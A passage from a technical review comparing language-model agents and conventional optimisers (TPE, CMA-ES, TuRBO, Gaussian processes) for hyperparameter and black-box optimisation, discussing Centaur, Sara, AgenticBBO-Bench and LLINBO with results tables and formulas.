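| CMA-ES | – | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
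| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, reconstruction | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | – | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, library version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Fixed-space agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The fixed-space agent hardly improved on the starting score of 0.991 in 24 hours, and random search did better. The agent changed the settings very little from one trial to the next. With each setting scaled from 0 to 1, consecutive trials were 0.06 apart on average, compared with 0.58 for CMA-ES and 1.38 for random search.

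Editing the code worked much better, at least with a capable model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 0.8 billion parameters, made no real progress (0.9910), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced failing scripts in 87–94% of its trials. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models when the study appeared, came within 0.0002 of TPE. With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.0019 and 0.0027, that is effectively a tie, although Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus "still falls short" of TPE.

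### What the memory crashes reveal

Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of this to crashes. A method that keeps track of its trials should learn to avoid combinations that use too much memory. TPE and CMA-ES did, and their crash rates were far below the 56% of random search. The reconstruction of LLAMBO still crashed in 48% of its trials, so the language model made little use of the crashed trials listed in its prompt.

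The case for poor tracking rests mostly on one method with one mid-sized model. The researchers also cite the library version's rate of 61%, but that version hides failed trials from the language model, so the model could not learn from them. SMAC, a conventional method with a complete record of its trials, still crashed 36% of the time. Even so, the researchers' explanation fits how the two kinds of system work. CMA-ES condenses its history into a few numbers that directly determine the next candidate, while a language model has to work out the pattern afresh from a long list of settings each time.

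The table does not support the study's stronger claim that avoiding crashes matters more than searching widely. The fixed-space agent almost never crashed and had the worst score, while SMAC crashed often and came close to TPE. Crashes also took less than 30 seconds each. Random search made 568 attempts on average, of which about 250 completed their five minutes of training, compared with about 282 for TPE. Losing a tenth of the useful runs cannot explain the difference between scores of 0.9873 and 0.9768, so the crashes look more like a result of poor search than its cause.

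### Centaur, half CMA-ES and half language model

Centaur is meant to combine the record-keeping of CMA-ES with a language model's knowledge of how to train networks. Each trial goes as follows:

1. CMA-ES proposes values for the 14 hyperparameters.
2. With a probability of 30%, the language model takes a turn. It receives the proposal, the mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials, and it may replace the proposal with its own.
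3. The training script tests the chosen configuration.
4. CMA-ES updates its mean, step size and covariance matrix with the result, whoever chose the configuration.

The prompt suggests staying near the mean when the step size is small and using knowledge of language models when it is large. Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES for the hybrid because its state is easy to put into words. The mean is a configuration and the step size is a single number, whereas TPE's distributions are harder to describe.

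The larger Qwen model replaced CMA-ES's proposal on every turn it had, and the smaller one did so on 95% of its turns. On those trials the language model is the optimiser, and CMA-ES's proposal is an input to its choice. Centaur is therefore closer to two optimisers taking turns and sharing their results than to delegation.

It had the best average score in the study, 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9739 with Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.8-billion-parameter model, which was useless at editing code, reached 0.9766.

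One trial shows the kind of change a language model makes. On trial 136 of one run, CMA-ES and the model disagreed on four settings:

| Setting | CMA-ES | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| How far back the layers look | All layers look far back | All layers look a short way back |
| Samples processed at once | 61 | 64 |
| Tokens per training step | 133,143 | 131,072 |
| One of the learning rates | 0.208 | 0.3 |

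The model chose a short context window, which saves memory, and this matters in a network with ten layers. It also chose two batch sizes that are powers of two, which suit the hardware better. The configuration scored 0.9837, the best result in that run so far.

Ferreira and colleagues present this as knowledge that CMA-ES could not have learned from scores alone. But nobody trained the configuration that CMA-ES proposed, so it might have scored just as well. One line of code could also round the batch sizes to powers of two. Over the whole run, the language model chose 88 of the 275 trials and found 6 of the 24 new best configurations, or about one for every 15 trials, while CMA-ES found about one for every 10. The model may still have helped indirectly, since its results also shifted the mean around which CMA-ES sampled its next candidates.

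### How much control the model should have

The researchers then varied the share of trials on which the language model took a turn. They ran the default share of 30% three times and the other shares only twice.

| Share of trials | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

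There is no consistent pattern when the language model proposes between 10% and 50% of the candidates. At 80% the result is much worse, and the larger model's 0.9902 is almost the same as the 0.9904 it reached as the fixed-space agent. CMA-ES apparently had too few of its own candidates to learn from and followed the model's cautious suggestions. This is the study's clearest evidence for leaving most of the search to the optimiser, but it covers only the Qwen models, because Ferreira and colleagues did not try an 80% share with Opus 4.6.

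The results in the table also make it less clear how much the language model's knowledge helps Centaur. The smallest model, used on only 10% of trials, scored 0.9744, very close to the 0.9739 of Opus 4.6, which was used on 30%. If knowledge of training were the main benefit, a model that knows more should have a clear advantage. An occasional change of direction from any source might help CMA-ES avoid getting stuck. A control that replaced the language model with random search or TPE on 30% of trials would have tested this, but the study compares Centaur only with complete methods.

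### How firm are the rankings?

With three runs per method, only the large differences are reliable. TPE's lead of 0.0136 over the fixed-space agent is many times the variation between runs, but its deficit of 0.0005 against Centaur with the 27B model is too small to be reliable. Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive. CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829 in its worst, so a lucky run without any language model nearly matched the best hybrid. Centaur's scores varied much less, which could benefit someone who can do only one run, but three runs are too few to measure variation well.

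The experimental conditions probably held the language models back. They could not look up papers or documentation, analyse the code with other tools or write a program to study past trials. The code-editing agent had to return the whole new script in a single reply, whereas Karpathy's design is for a full coding agent such as Claude or Codex. Ferreira and colleagues report that Karpathy's own agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 experiments, although on a different GPU.

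The study also did not run its strongest models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the fixed-space agent. It used them only to edit code or as part of Centaur. The finding that conventional methods win in a fixed space therefore comes from tests of small and mid-sized models, and all the results come from a single task.

### Five trials instead of three hundred

Huai and colleagues tested stronger models in fixed spaces. AgentHPOBench has 30 tasks from published machine-learning projects, including image recognition, forecasting and reinforcement learning. In each task, an agent first sees the result of a baseline configuration and then has five trials to improve on it. Both the baseline and the trials use about 10% of the original training budget.

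The score for a task is (s − b)/(a − b), where b is the baseline's result, s is the result of the last trial and a is the published result. Matching the baseline gives 0 and matching the published result gives 1. Scores are clipped to the range −1 to 1. The second column of figures below uses the best of the five trials instead of the last.

| Method | Last trial | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
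| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

BOHB normally combines Bayesian optimisation with a scheme for stopping bad runs early, but only the Bayesian optimisation was usable here. All three conventional methods look poor when judged by their last trial, but they beat all six open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves when judged by their best. Random search is also statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5 on that second measure. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a large lead on both.

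Classifying scientific papers is a task that shows why it matters so much whether a run is scored by its best trial or its last. The baseline had an accuracy of 83.5%, and the published result was 85.1%. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.0% on its first trial but fell to 81.0% on its fifth. The run scores 0.94 if judged by its best trial and −1 if judged by its last. Sonnet 4.6 started at 82.2%, went back to the baseline with one change, reached 85.2% on the third trial and stayed there.

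Huai and colleagues score the last trial because they want to know whether an agent can keep an improvement. For someone who needs a good configuration, the best trial is the fairer measure. Conventional optimisers explore and then return their best trial, so the last one may be only exploratory. A harness can do the same for a language model by saving its best result.

Sonnet 4.6 led where Ferreira and colleagues' fixed-space agent failed, but the two experiments differ in more than the model. Five trials give a conventional optimiser very few results to learn from. TPE chooses at random until it has two results, and CMA-ES would not complete its first group of candidates. A language model can make a sensible first guess. The agents also received a description of the task, the training logs and the published result to aim for, while the conventional methods had only the scores. When the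 researchers withheld the trial results from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, so it made some use of feedback as well as prior knowledge. The researchers ran each commercial model only once.

A language model therefore looks most useful when each trial takes so much compute that only a handful are possible. With several hundred trials, TPE and CMA-ES can gather enough data to make up for starting without prior knowledge of the problem.

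### When the model does not know the problem

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) removed the language models' advantage of knowing what they were tuning. Three models, the largest being DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 50 trials to minimise functions, given only the search limits and the results so far. The table shows how many problems the plain language model won and lost against CMA-ES or Centaur, averaged over the three models.

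| Problems | Against CMA-ES | Against Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions, 2 variables | 82–18 | 81–19 |
| 100 physical systems, 2 variables | 40–60 | 33–67 |
| 48 standard test functions, 2 variables | 26–22 | 23–25 |
| 48 standard test functions, 5 variables | 13–35 | 10–38 |

The invented functions had many low points, and the plain models did very well by moving to the nearest one. They did worse where the best point was isolated and finding it took exploration. When Redko and colleagues gave them ten random points, their next proposal was always closest to the best of the ten. The fixed-space agent's tiny steps are consistent with this pattern. Redko and colleagues suggest that it arises because a language model's weights stay fixed during the run, so a result can change only the text the model reads, whereas CMA-ES changes its own parameters after each result.

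Centaur did slightly better than CMA-ES against the plain model in all four rows, in one case by a single problem. The study did not compare the two directly, so this is weak evidence that the hybrid helps. If the hybrid does help, knowledge of neural networks cannot be the reason, because these problems did not involve neural networks.

### Changing more than the settings

On Karpathy's task, TPE matched an agent that could rewrite the whole script by tuning just 14 hyperparameters, but this result is not typical. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 improve machine-learning methods on scientific benchmarks, with eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours. In one version of the experiment, the agent could only run random search and TPE over the exposed hyperparameters. This form of delegated optimisation in a narrow space did much worse than the unrestricted agent on every benchmark.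 Earlier researchers had tuned the starting configuration on ten of the twenty benchmarks, which left less for an optimiser to find. Karpathy's script may have had more room for improvement in its hyperparameters, especially since the best batch size depends on the five-minute limit.

An optimiser can search only the space it is given, but a code-editing agent can enlarge that space. Ferreira and colleagues propose pairing such an agent with CMA-ES as future work. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) does something close to this on small test problems. The language model writes the structure of a program, such as an optimisation algorithm with momentum and restarts, and CMA-ES tunes the numbers in it. On three standard test functions, this combination beat a language model that chose both structure and numbers, in some cases by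 many orders of magnitude.

Some researchers still let the language model choose the numbers. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduces LLMTuna, which gives a model the past trials and prompts it for the next configuration. Users can also include the training code and notes on how the settings behave. Other researchers give the model a complete Bayesian optimiser to operate. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) take this approach with Sara in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, and report that it performs substantially better than Centaur.

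## Agents that run Bayesian optimisation

Brunzema and colleagues built the agent Sara at Meta. Unlike Centaur, Sara has no fixed share of trials. Before each trial, it can get a proposal from its Bayesian optimiser and then accept, change or ignore it. The optimiser's main strength is its surrogate, usually a Gaussian process.

### Predictions with a margin of error

A Gaussian process predicts a candidate's score from earlier trials and gives more weight to trials with similar settings. A function called the kernel measures this similarity. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two candidates and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls from 1 as d increases from zero.

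Suppose ℓ is 1 and the only trial so far scored 2, on a scale where 0 is average. If measurements are exact, the prediction for another candidate is μ = 2k and its uncertainty is σ = √(1 − k²). At a distance of 1, k is 0.61, so the prediction is 1.21 with an uncertainty of 0.80. At a distance of 3, k is 0.01, so the prediction is almost 0 and the uncertainty almost 1, nearly the same as before the trial.

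Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, give the formulas for any number of trials:

μ(x) = **k**ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹**y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **y** lists the scores so far, **k** holds the candidate's similarity to each trial, K holds the trials' similarity to one another, and λ² allows for noise. Because of K, ten trials in nearly the same place count for much less than ten trials spread out. The scores do not appear in the second formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the trials were.

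### TuRBO's moving search region

With many settings, the uncertainty is high almost everywhere. Twenty settings with just three levels each allow nearly 3.5 billion combinations (3²⁰), and a few hundred trials leave almost all of them far from any tested combination. An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty then leads the optimiser to keep exploring and neglect the good candidates it has already found. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) adds that a single Gaussian process assumes the objective varies equally quickly in every part of the space, which is often false.

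Their remedy, TuRBO, models only a box around the best candidate so far. With every setting scaled from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Centre a box with side length L on the best candidate.
2. Fit a Gaussian process and propose candidates inside the box.
3. After several improvements in a row, double L, up to a maximum.
4. After several failures in a row, halve L.
5. When L falls below a minimum, discard the box and its model and start a new one.

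*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) starts the box's base side length, L, at 0.8, doubles it after three successes and caps it at 1.6. With 20 settings, halving L once cuts the box's volume by a factor of about a million. The box is longer in directions where the objective changes slowly. For example, if two settings have lengthscales of 0.1 and 0.4 and L is 0.4, the sides are 0.2 and 0.8, and the area is still 0.4².

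TuRBO picks candidates by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random function from the Gaussian process and tests that function's best point. The draws differ most where the model is least certain, so those areas still get some trials. TuRBO can also run several boxes at once and test the best point across all of them.

On a robot-pushing problem with 14 settings, TuRBO with one box reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, while an earlier method for large problems had a median of 8.3 after 30,000. The design's weakness is that its separate local models do not form one consistent model of the whole space. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) still lists this as an open problem.

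### What Sara can ask for and change

TuRBO adapts its search region, but by rules that its designers fixed in advance. Sara leaves such decisions to a language model. Its optimiser, lenz, is a separate program that fits Gaussian processes and responds to typed commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| suggest | Proposes candidates, if required within given limits or close to the best one so far |
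| predict | Gives the expected result and uncertainty for the agent's own candidates |
| score | Ranks the agent's own candidates by the acquisition function |
| diagnostics | Reports how well the model predicts trials left out of the fit, and which settings matter |
| set-bounds, set-acqf | Narrow the search region or change the acquisition function |
| set-objectives, set-constraints | Change what lenz optimises and which limits apply |
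| submit, observe | Record the chosen candidate and its measured result |

The agent can compare several proposals before choosing one to test, because only real trials count against the budget. As with Centaur, the optimiser for a given trial is whichever of the two chose the candidate.

Brunzema and colleagues found that without firm instructions, the agent sometimes left every decision to lenz, which reduced the system to ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The final instructions make the agent responsible for each choice and require it to state a reason before each submission. Even so, agents trained for coding sometimes wrote loops that requested and tested proposals without any reasoning in between.

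When the agent was given a description of the problem, it soon moved from requesting general proposals to requesting proposals within a region it had chosen, and then near the best result. It checked the diagnostics mostly in the middle of a run. On the chemistry task where the researchers tracked this, it rarely made lasting changes to the bounds or the acquisition function.

### Results with and without a description

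The benchmarks compare Sara with Ax, a well-tuned conventional Bayesian optimiser, and with LLAMBO and Centaur, which both used Claude Opus 4.8. On each problem, every method had the same number of trials, from 40 for the reactions to 200 for the largest test function. The table gives the median gap over ten runs between the best result found and the best possible one, so lower is better.

| Problem | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
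|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No description* | | | | | |
| Branin, 2 settings | 0.0006 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 |
| Hartmann, 6 settings | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley, 10 settings | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 | 3.54 |
| Ackley, 20 settings | 6.54 | 17.72 | 15.06 | 7.40 | 0.78 |
| *Reaction yield, described* | | | | | |
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 1.31 | 38.61 | 20.47 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
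| Mizoroki–Heck | 2.25 | 24.58 | 39.04 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 7.43 | 38.78 | 66.87 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Grignard | 7.01 | 36.63 | 22.52 | 1.83 | 0.07 |
| *Neural networks, described* | | | | | |
| Airlines | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Covertype | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Dionis | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |

Without a description, Sara with Opus 4.8 does about as well as Ax. Brunzema and colleagues write that it slightly outperforms Ax on the 20-setting Ackley function, but Sara's final median is a little worse and their runs have almost the same spread. LLAMBO and Centaur do much worse on these functions. On a constrained version of Hartmann, LLAMBO has a gap of 3.02, compared with 2.28 for a method that just spreads its trials evenly.

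A description helps most on the reactions. The one for the Grignard reaction, for instance, names the reaction and mentions anhydrous (water-free) ether. LLAMBO started well but then stalled, while Sara used lenz to refine its first guesses. Without the description, Sara converged at about the same rate as Ax, so the gain came from chemical knowledge.

However, these experiments were simulated, with each yield calculated by multiplying seven factors. The researchers placed each reaction's optimum where textbook chemistry would suggest. The Grignard optimum, for example, is at 5 °C with no water. The benchmark therefore rewards prior knowledge that is correct by design, and it gives little indication of how Sara would perform on a reaction that departs from the textbook.

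Centaur's poor results may also partly reflect how short the searches were. It spent its first ten trials on CMA-ES alone, a quarter of the 40-trial budget on the reactions. With six settings, CMA-ES normally draws nine candidates per round, so 40 trials allow only about four rounds. Ferreira and colleagues had given Centaur about 275 trials. Sara's lead is good evidence that it is better on short searches, but doesn't settle which is better on long ones.

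On the neural-network tasks, LLAMBO came close to Sara on two of three datasets. Knowing which settings usually work was apparently enough on those two, and the surrogate added little.

### Taking the surrogate away

To measure the surrogate's contribution, Brunzema and colleagues ran the same agent with the same instructions but hid lenz's predictions and proposals. The agent could still record trials and write programs. Even without them, it did better than LLAMBO and Centaur, so part of Sara's lead comes from letting an agent analyse its results rather than from the Gaussian process.

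In place of lenz, the agent spread its early trials over the search space, adjusted one setting at a time, or fitted simple curves around the best point. On one problem it wrote its own Gaussian process and a complete Bayesian optimiser in Python without any scientific libraries.

On the reaction and neural network tasks, the agent without the surrogate reached about the same final results as the full system and was faster on two of them. These objectives depend mostly on a few settings with largely separate effects, so adjusting them one at a time works well. On Hartmann and Ackley, where the settings interact, the full system converged more reliably.

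The agent's memory of standard test functions complicates the results on them. Although the researchers had renamed the settings and moved the optimum, the agent without the surrogate still recognised Ackley in all ten runs and Hartmann in four of ten, and then exploited what it knew about the function's shape. To rule this out, the researchers generated random functions, with 4 to 16 settings, which could not have appeared in any training text. The full system clearly won at every size.

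That test also favours lenz because the researchers drew the functions from a Gaussian process, so the surrogate's assumptions about smoothness suited them unusually well. A real objective with sudden jumps or large flat areas would be harder for the surrogate.

### A new requirement halfway through

In another demonstration, Sara tuned a simulated language model's size, training data, learning rate and dropout. The user first asked for the lowest prediction error using at most 500 PFLOP of compute (1 PFLOP is 10¹⁵ calculations). After about 20 trials, the user asked instead for the best trade-offs between error and compute, with compute ranging from 200 to 700 PFLOP.

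The answer to the new question is a Pareto front, the set of options where neither quantity can be improved without worsening the other. Sara made compute a second objective instead of a constraint, set the new limits and chose an acquisition function for two objectives. Because lenz stores the raw results and refits its models each time, it could still use the earlier trials.

The simulation estimates compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with 37.7 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 450 PFLOP, which is within the first limit. Training it on 3 billion tokens takes about 680 PFLOP, which exceeds the first limit but not the second. If lenz had recorded the 3-billion-token trial only as "not allowed", its result would have been lost when the question changed.

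This was a single demonstration without a comparison, and a specialist could have entered the same changes by hand. Such changes can also introduce a silent formulation failure in the middle of the run. Sara's instructions tell it to ask when an objective or limit is missing, but it can still misread a complete request.

### Five domains under one budget

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, reach a less favourable verdict on giving agents a surrogate. Their AgenticBBO-Bench has 77 tasks in five domains, and in each task all methods start from the same results and get the same number of new trials:

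| Domain | Tasks | Starting results | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 24 | 20 | 100 |
| Hyperparameters | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Database settings | 6 | 50 | 200 |
| Chip layout | 12 | 50 | 200 |
| Molecules | 10 | 50 | 200 |

The score compares each result with two reference points. One is b, the best starting result, and the other is r, the final result of a conventional Gaussian-process optimiser with the same start and budget. A result of b earns a quality of 0 and a result of r earns 0.6, with a straight line in between. Above r, on tasks with no known optimum, the quality approaches 1 gradually:

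q = 1 − 0.4 exp(−1.5 (y − r)/(r − b))

The final score is S = 0.7 × (average quality of the best result so far, over all trials) + 0.3 × (final quality).

Suppose b is 80% accuracy and r is 90%. A method whose best result so far is 85%, 90%, 90% and 95% after each of four trials has qualities of 0.30, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.81, and scores 0.65. A method that stays at 80% until it reaches 95% on the last trial scores 0.39, although it ends with the same result. The benchmark therefore heavily rewards a good early guess.

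The budget counts only evaluations of the objective, not reasoning, writing code or querying tools, however long these take. This is reasonable if each trial takes a day in a laboratory. But in the database tasks, a stored model predicts the performance almost instantly, so a conventional optimiser could run a great many extra trials in the time taken by one long session with a language model.

The main comparison used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model. The "direct" version received the description and the results in its prompt and replied with the next candidate. The "agentic" version also had a workspace where it could run Python and look up past trials. Neither had a ready-made optimiser. The table compares their scores with those of conventional methods, with two runs per task.

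| Method | Functions | Hyperparameters | Databases | Chips | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 | 0.565 |
| Agentic | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.840 |
| Gaussian process | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 | – |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.499 | 0.311 | – |
| TPE | 0.481 | 0.344 | 0.458 | 0.339 | – |

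The workspace improved results in every domain, by 30% on average. Outside the database tasks, the agent beat every conventional method, although its lead in chip layout was only 0.017.

The agent's biggest lead is on the molecule tasks, and much of it comes from the task descriptions. In one task, the agent must find a molecule that resembles both camphor and menthol, and the description gives both structures and explains how the benchmark measures similarity. The agent can start from these structures, whereas the conventional methods learn only from the scores of molecules they have tested. The agent could also have rebuilt the scoring formula in its workspace, since the formula is published and not difficult to reproduce, although its instructions forbid this.

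TuRBO's clear win on databases fits its design, which is meant for problems with many settings. At least one of these tasks has 196, from the size of a memory cache to the number of simultaneous operations. The agent could read what each setting does, but the evaluator was a statistical model of a database, and a setting that matters in practice may have no effect in that model. With 200 trials, TuRBO could learn which settings affected the model from the results alone.

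### Adding a Gaussian process to the agent

Chen and colleagues then gave the agent tools modelled on Sara's. On eight tasks with four runs each, the average score fell from 0.589 without the tools to 0.574 when the agent could ask for proposals, and to 0.538 with the full set, which also included predictions, diagnostics and control over the search region.

The first drop is small compared with the changes on individual tasks:

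| Task | Agent alone | With proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Function 2 | 0.629 | 0.643 |
| Function 15 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
| Breast cancer classifier | 0.571 | 0.538 |
| Diabetes classifier | 0.627 | 0.583 |
| PostgreSQL database | 0.503 | 0.680 |
| Sysbench database | 0.460 | 0.315 |
| Adaptec1 chip | 0.768 | 0.724 |
| Bigblue1 chip | 0.709 | 0.556 |

Even with the full set of tools, the agent did part of the search itself, using only its own Python code in 35% of rounds and Python together with the tools in another 17%.

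In the Bigblue1 task, the agent must place 32 large blocks on a chip so that the wires between them are as short as possible. In one run, it used code to fit a linear model to the layouts it had seen, then used the pattern to construct a new one. The run's best score rose from 0.551 after the first trial to 0.664 after the fourth, and ended at 0.676. The agent had in effect made its own surrogate, better suited to this problem than a general Gaussian process with 64 coordinates, so an agent described as "without a surrogate" may still be using one.

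### The value of names and advice

Another experiment hid what the agent was optimising. On six hyperparameter, database and chip tasks, the agent scored 0.465 when every setting had a name like x₁ and a range from 0 to 1, and 0.595 when it was given the real names, ranges and meanings. Part of this gain may come from the ranges and units rather than the names, since the anonymous version hid both.

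Adding expert background reduced the average to 0.569, helping on two tasks and hurting on two others. To find out why, Chen and colleagues made up three functions with 12 settings, of which only four had any effect. The agent scored 0.685 without advice and 0.872 when it was told which four mattered and the function's general shape. When it was told the right shape but the wrong four settings, it scored 0.682, so the wrong settings cancelled the benefit of knowing the shape.

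### When to hand over the search

An agent can run the whole search, steer a numerical optimiser, start the search and hand it over, or write an optimiser in advance. The study of these roles used the two functions and the two classifiers from the table above.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent starts, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
| Agent starts, then local search | 0.533 |
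| Agent starts, then Gaussian process | 0.524 |
| Agent steers a Gaussian process | 0.516 |
| Optimiser written in advance | 0.501 |
| TuRBO throughout | 0.475 |
| Gaussian process throughout | 0.451 |

TuRBO took over from the agent after 16 of 50 trials on the functions and 8 of 25 on the classifiers. It finished the search without further calls to the language model, and the score was as good as if the agent had continued. A user would therefore pay for only about a third of the agent's rounds.

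The scoring formula favours handoffs because an early success raises the average for the rest of the run, regardless of later results. But all three handoffs began with the same trials from the agent. TuRBO's lead over the other two must come from the later trials, so the choice of second optimiser matters.

The agent that steered a Gaussian process had much less freedom than Sara. It could choose the kernel and the acquisition function, but it couldn't narrow the search region or propose a candidate. Its result of 0.516 is therefore weak evidence about Sara's design. The agent that could ask for proposals and override them is a closer match. Its results on the same four tasks average 0.579, slightly above every arrangement in the table.

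The average score of the optimisers written in advance understates how well some of them performed. In each of six sessions, the agent revised a program up to six times on practice tasks, and the researchers then tested one version on new tasks. The three programs for mathematical functions averaged 0.554, compared with 0.538 for the live agent on the same two functions, and they needed no language model while running. The best of them combined a Gaussian process with a moving search region, as TuRBO does.

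The three hyperparameter programs averaged 0.447, against 0.599 for the live agent. One scored 0.607 during practice but 0.279 on the new tasks. Tool-making thus worked well on anonymous functions, where a live agent has no relevant knowledge to use, but was unreliable where knowledge of the classifier could help.

### Seven models on five tasks

Chen and colleagues also compared seven language models on one task from each domain, with one run per task. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published task scores.

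| Model | Databases | Chips | All five | Without molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.591 | 0.579 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.299 | 0.673 | 0.584 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.193 | 0.443 | 0.512 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.364 | 0.125 | 0.507 | 0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.134 | 0.275 | 0.434 | 0.337 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.032 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.039 | 0.315 | 0.368 | 0.256 |
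| Gaussian process | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.530 |

OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came first with a score of 0.591, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.584 at a far lower list price per token. With only one run per task, that difference is too small to show which model is better. Flash was also the default model for the rest of the study, so the set-up may suit it particularly well.

Outside molecular design, only Astra beat the conventional Gaussian-process optimiser on average. On the database with 196 settings, the other six models all did worse than that optimiser. A user with a large numerical problem and no access to the best model would probably do better with a conventional optimiser.

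### Why the two studies disagree

Brunzema and colleagues found that the surrogate made their agent better and more reliable, while Chen and colleagues found that it lowered their agent's average performance. Differences between the surrogates probably don't explain the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues adapted their Gaussian process and tools from Sara's.

The choice of tasks explains more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, proposals raised the average from 0.538 to 0.598 on the two anonymous functions but lowered it from 0.606 to 0.566 on the six tasks with real names. Brunzema and colleagues also found a clear benefit on random functions and little or none on described reactions and neural networks. Both sets of results suggest that a surrogate helps most when an agent has only numbers to go on. However, two functions are a small sample, and the PostgreSQL task is an exception.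 Offering the tools on the same real tasks with the names hidden would test this directly.

The instructions also differed. Sara's agent receives a long guide on when to trust the model and how to combine its commands, and Brunzema and colleagues report that the guide's wording noticeably affects the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues added the tools but left the task prompts unchanged. Their tools also have no direct equivalent of Sara's command for requesting a proposal near the best result, which Sara used more and more as a search went on.

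Sara's main results come from Opus 4.8, while the benchmark's come from the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Brunzema and colleagues replaced Opus with the smaller Haiku 4.5, performance fell much more on the 10-setting Ackley function, where the agent depended most on lenz, than on the described tasks. A weaker model may therefore gain less from a large set of tools. No experiment has yet varied the model while keeping the tasks and instructions the same across both systems.

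### Limiting bad proposals

In both systems, the agent can override the optimiser as often as it likes, and a run of bad decisions could waste the whole budget. LLINBO instead sets limits in advance. At each trial, the language model and a Gaussian process both have a candidate, and one of three rules determines what happens:

- **Transient.** The system uses the language model's candidate often at first and less and less over time.
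- **Justify.** It rejects the language model's candidate if its acquisition score falls too far below the best available.
- **Constrained.** It treats the candidate as a hint that there may be a good region nearby, and adjusts the surrogate if the data so far allow it.

The first rule could have the language model choose the candidate at trial t with probability 1/√t. The model would then choose about 19 of the first 100 candidates but only about 62 of the first 1,000.

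The second rule needs a tolerance. Suppose the Gaussian process's best candidate has an acquisition score of 12 and the tolerance is 2. A proposal from the language model that scores 10.5 passes, while one that scores 8.5 fails, and the system tests the Gaussian process's candidate instead. Chang and colleagues recommend reducing the tolerance as results accumulate. At a tolerance of 1, the proposal that scores 10.5 would also fail.

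The third rule draws several possible scores for the proposal from the Gaussian process and keeps those above the highest score the process currently predicts anywhere. It fits a separate model to each remaining score as if it were a real result, then uses the average of these models to choose the next trial. If no scores remain, it ignores the proposal.

Chang and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. The regret of a trial is the difference between the best possible score and the one obtained. Under the first two rules, total regret grows no faster than for a standard Bayesian optimiser, even if the language model makes the worst possible proposals. The third rule nearly achieves this. The proof requires a sufficiently smooth objective. For the first rule, it also requires that the language model's expected number of turns over T trials grow no faster than √T. The 1/√t schedule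 meets this condition, but Centaur's constant 30% would not, because the number of turns would grow in proportion to T.

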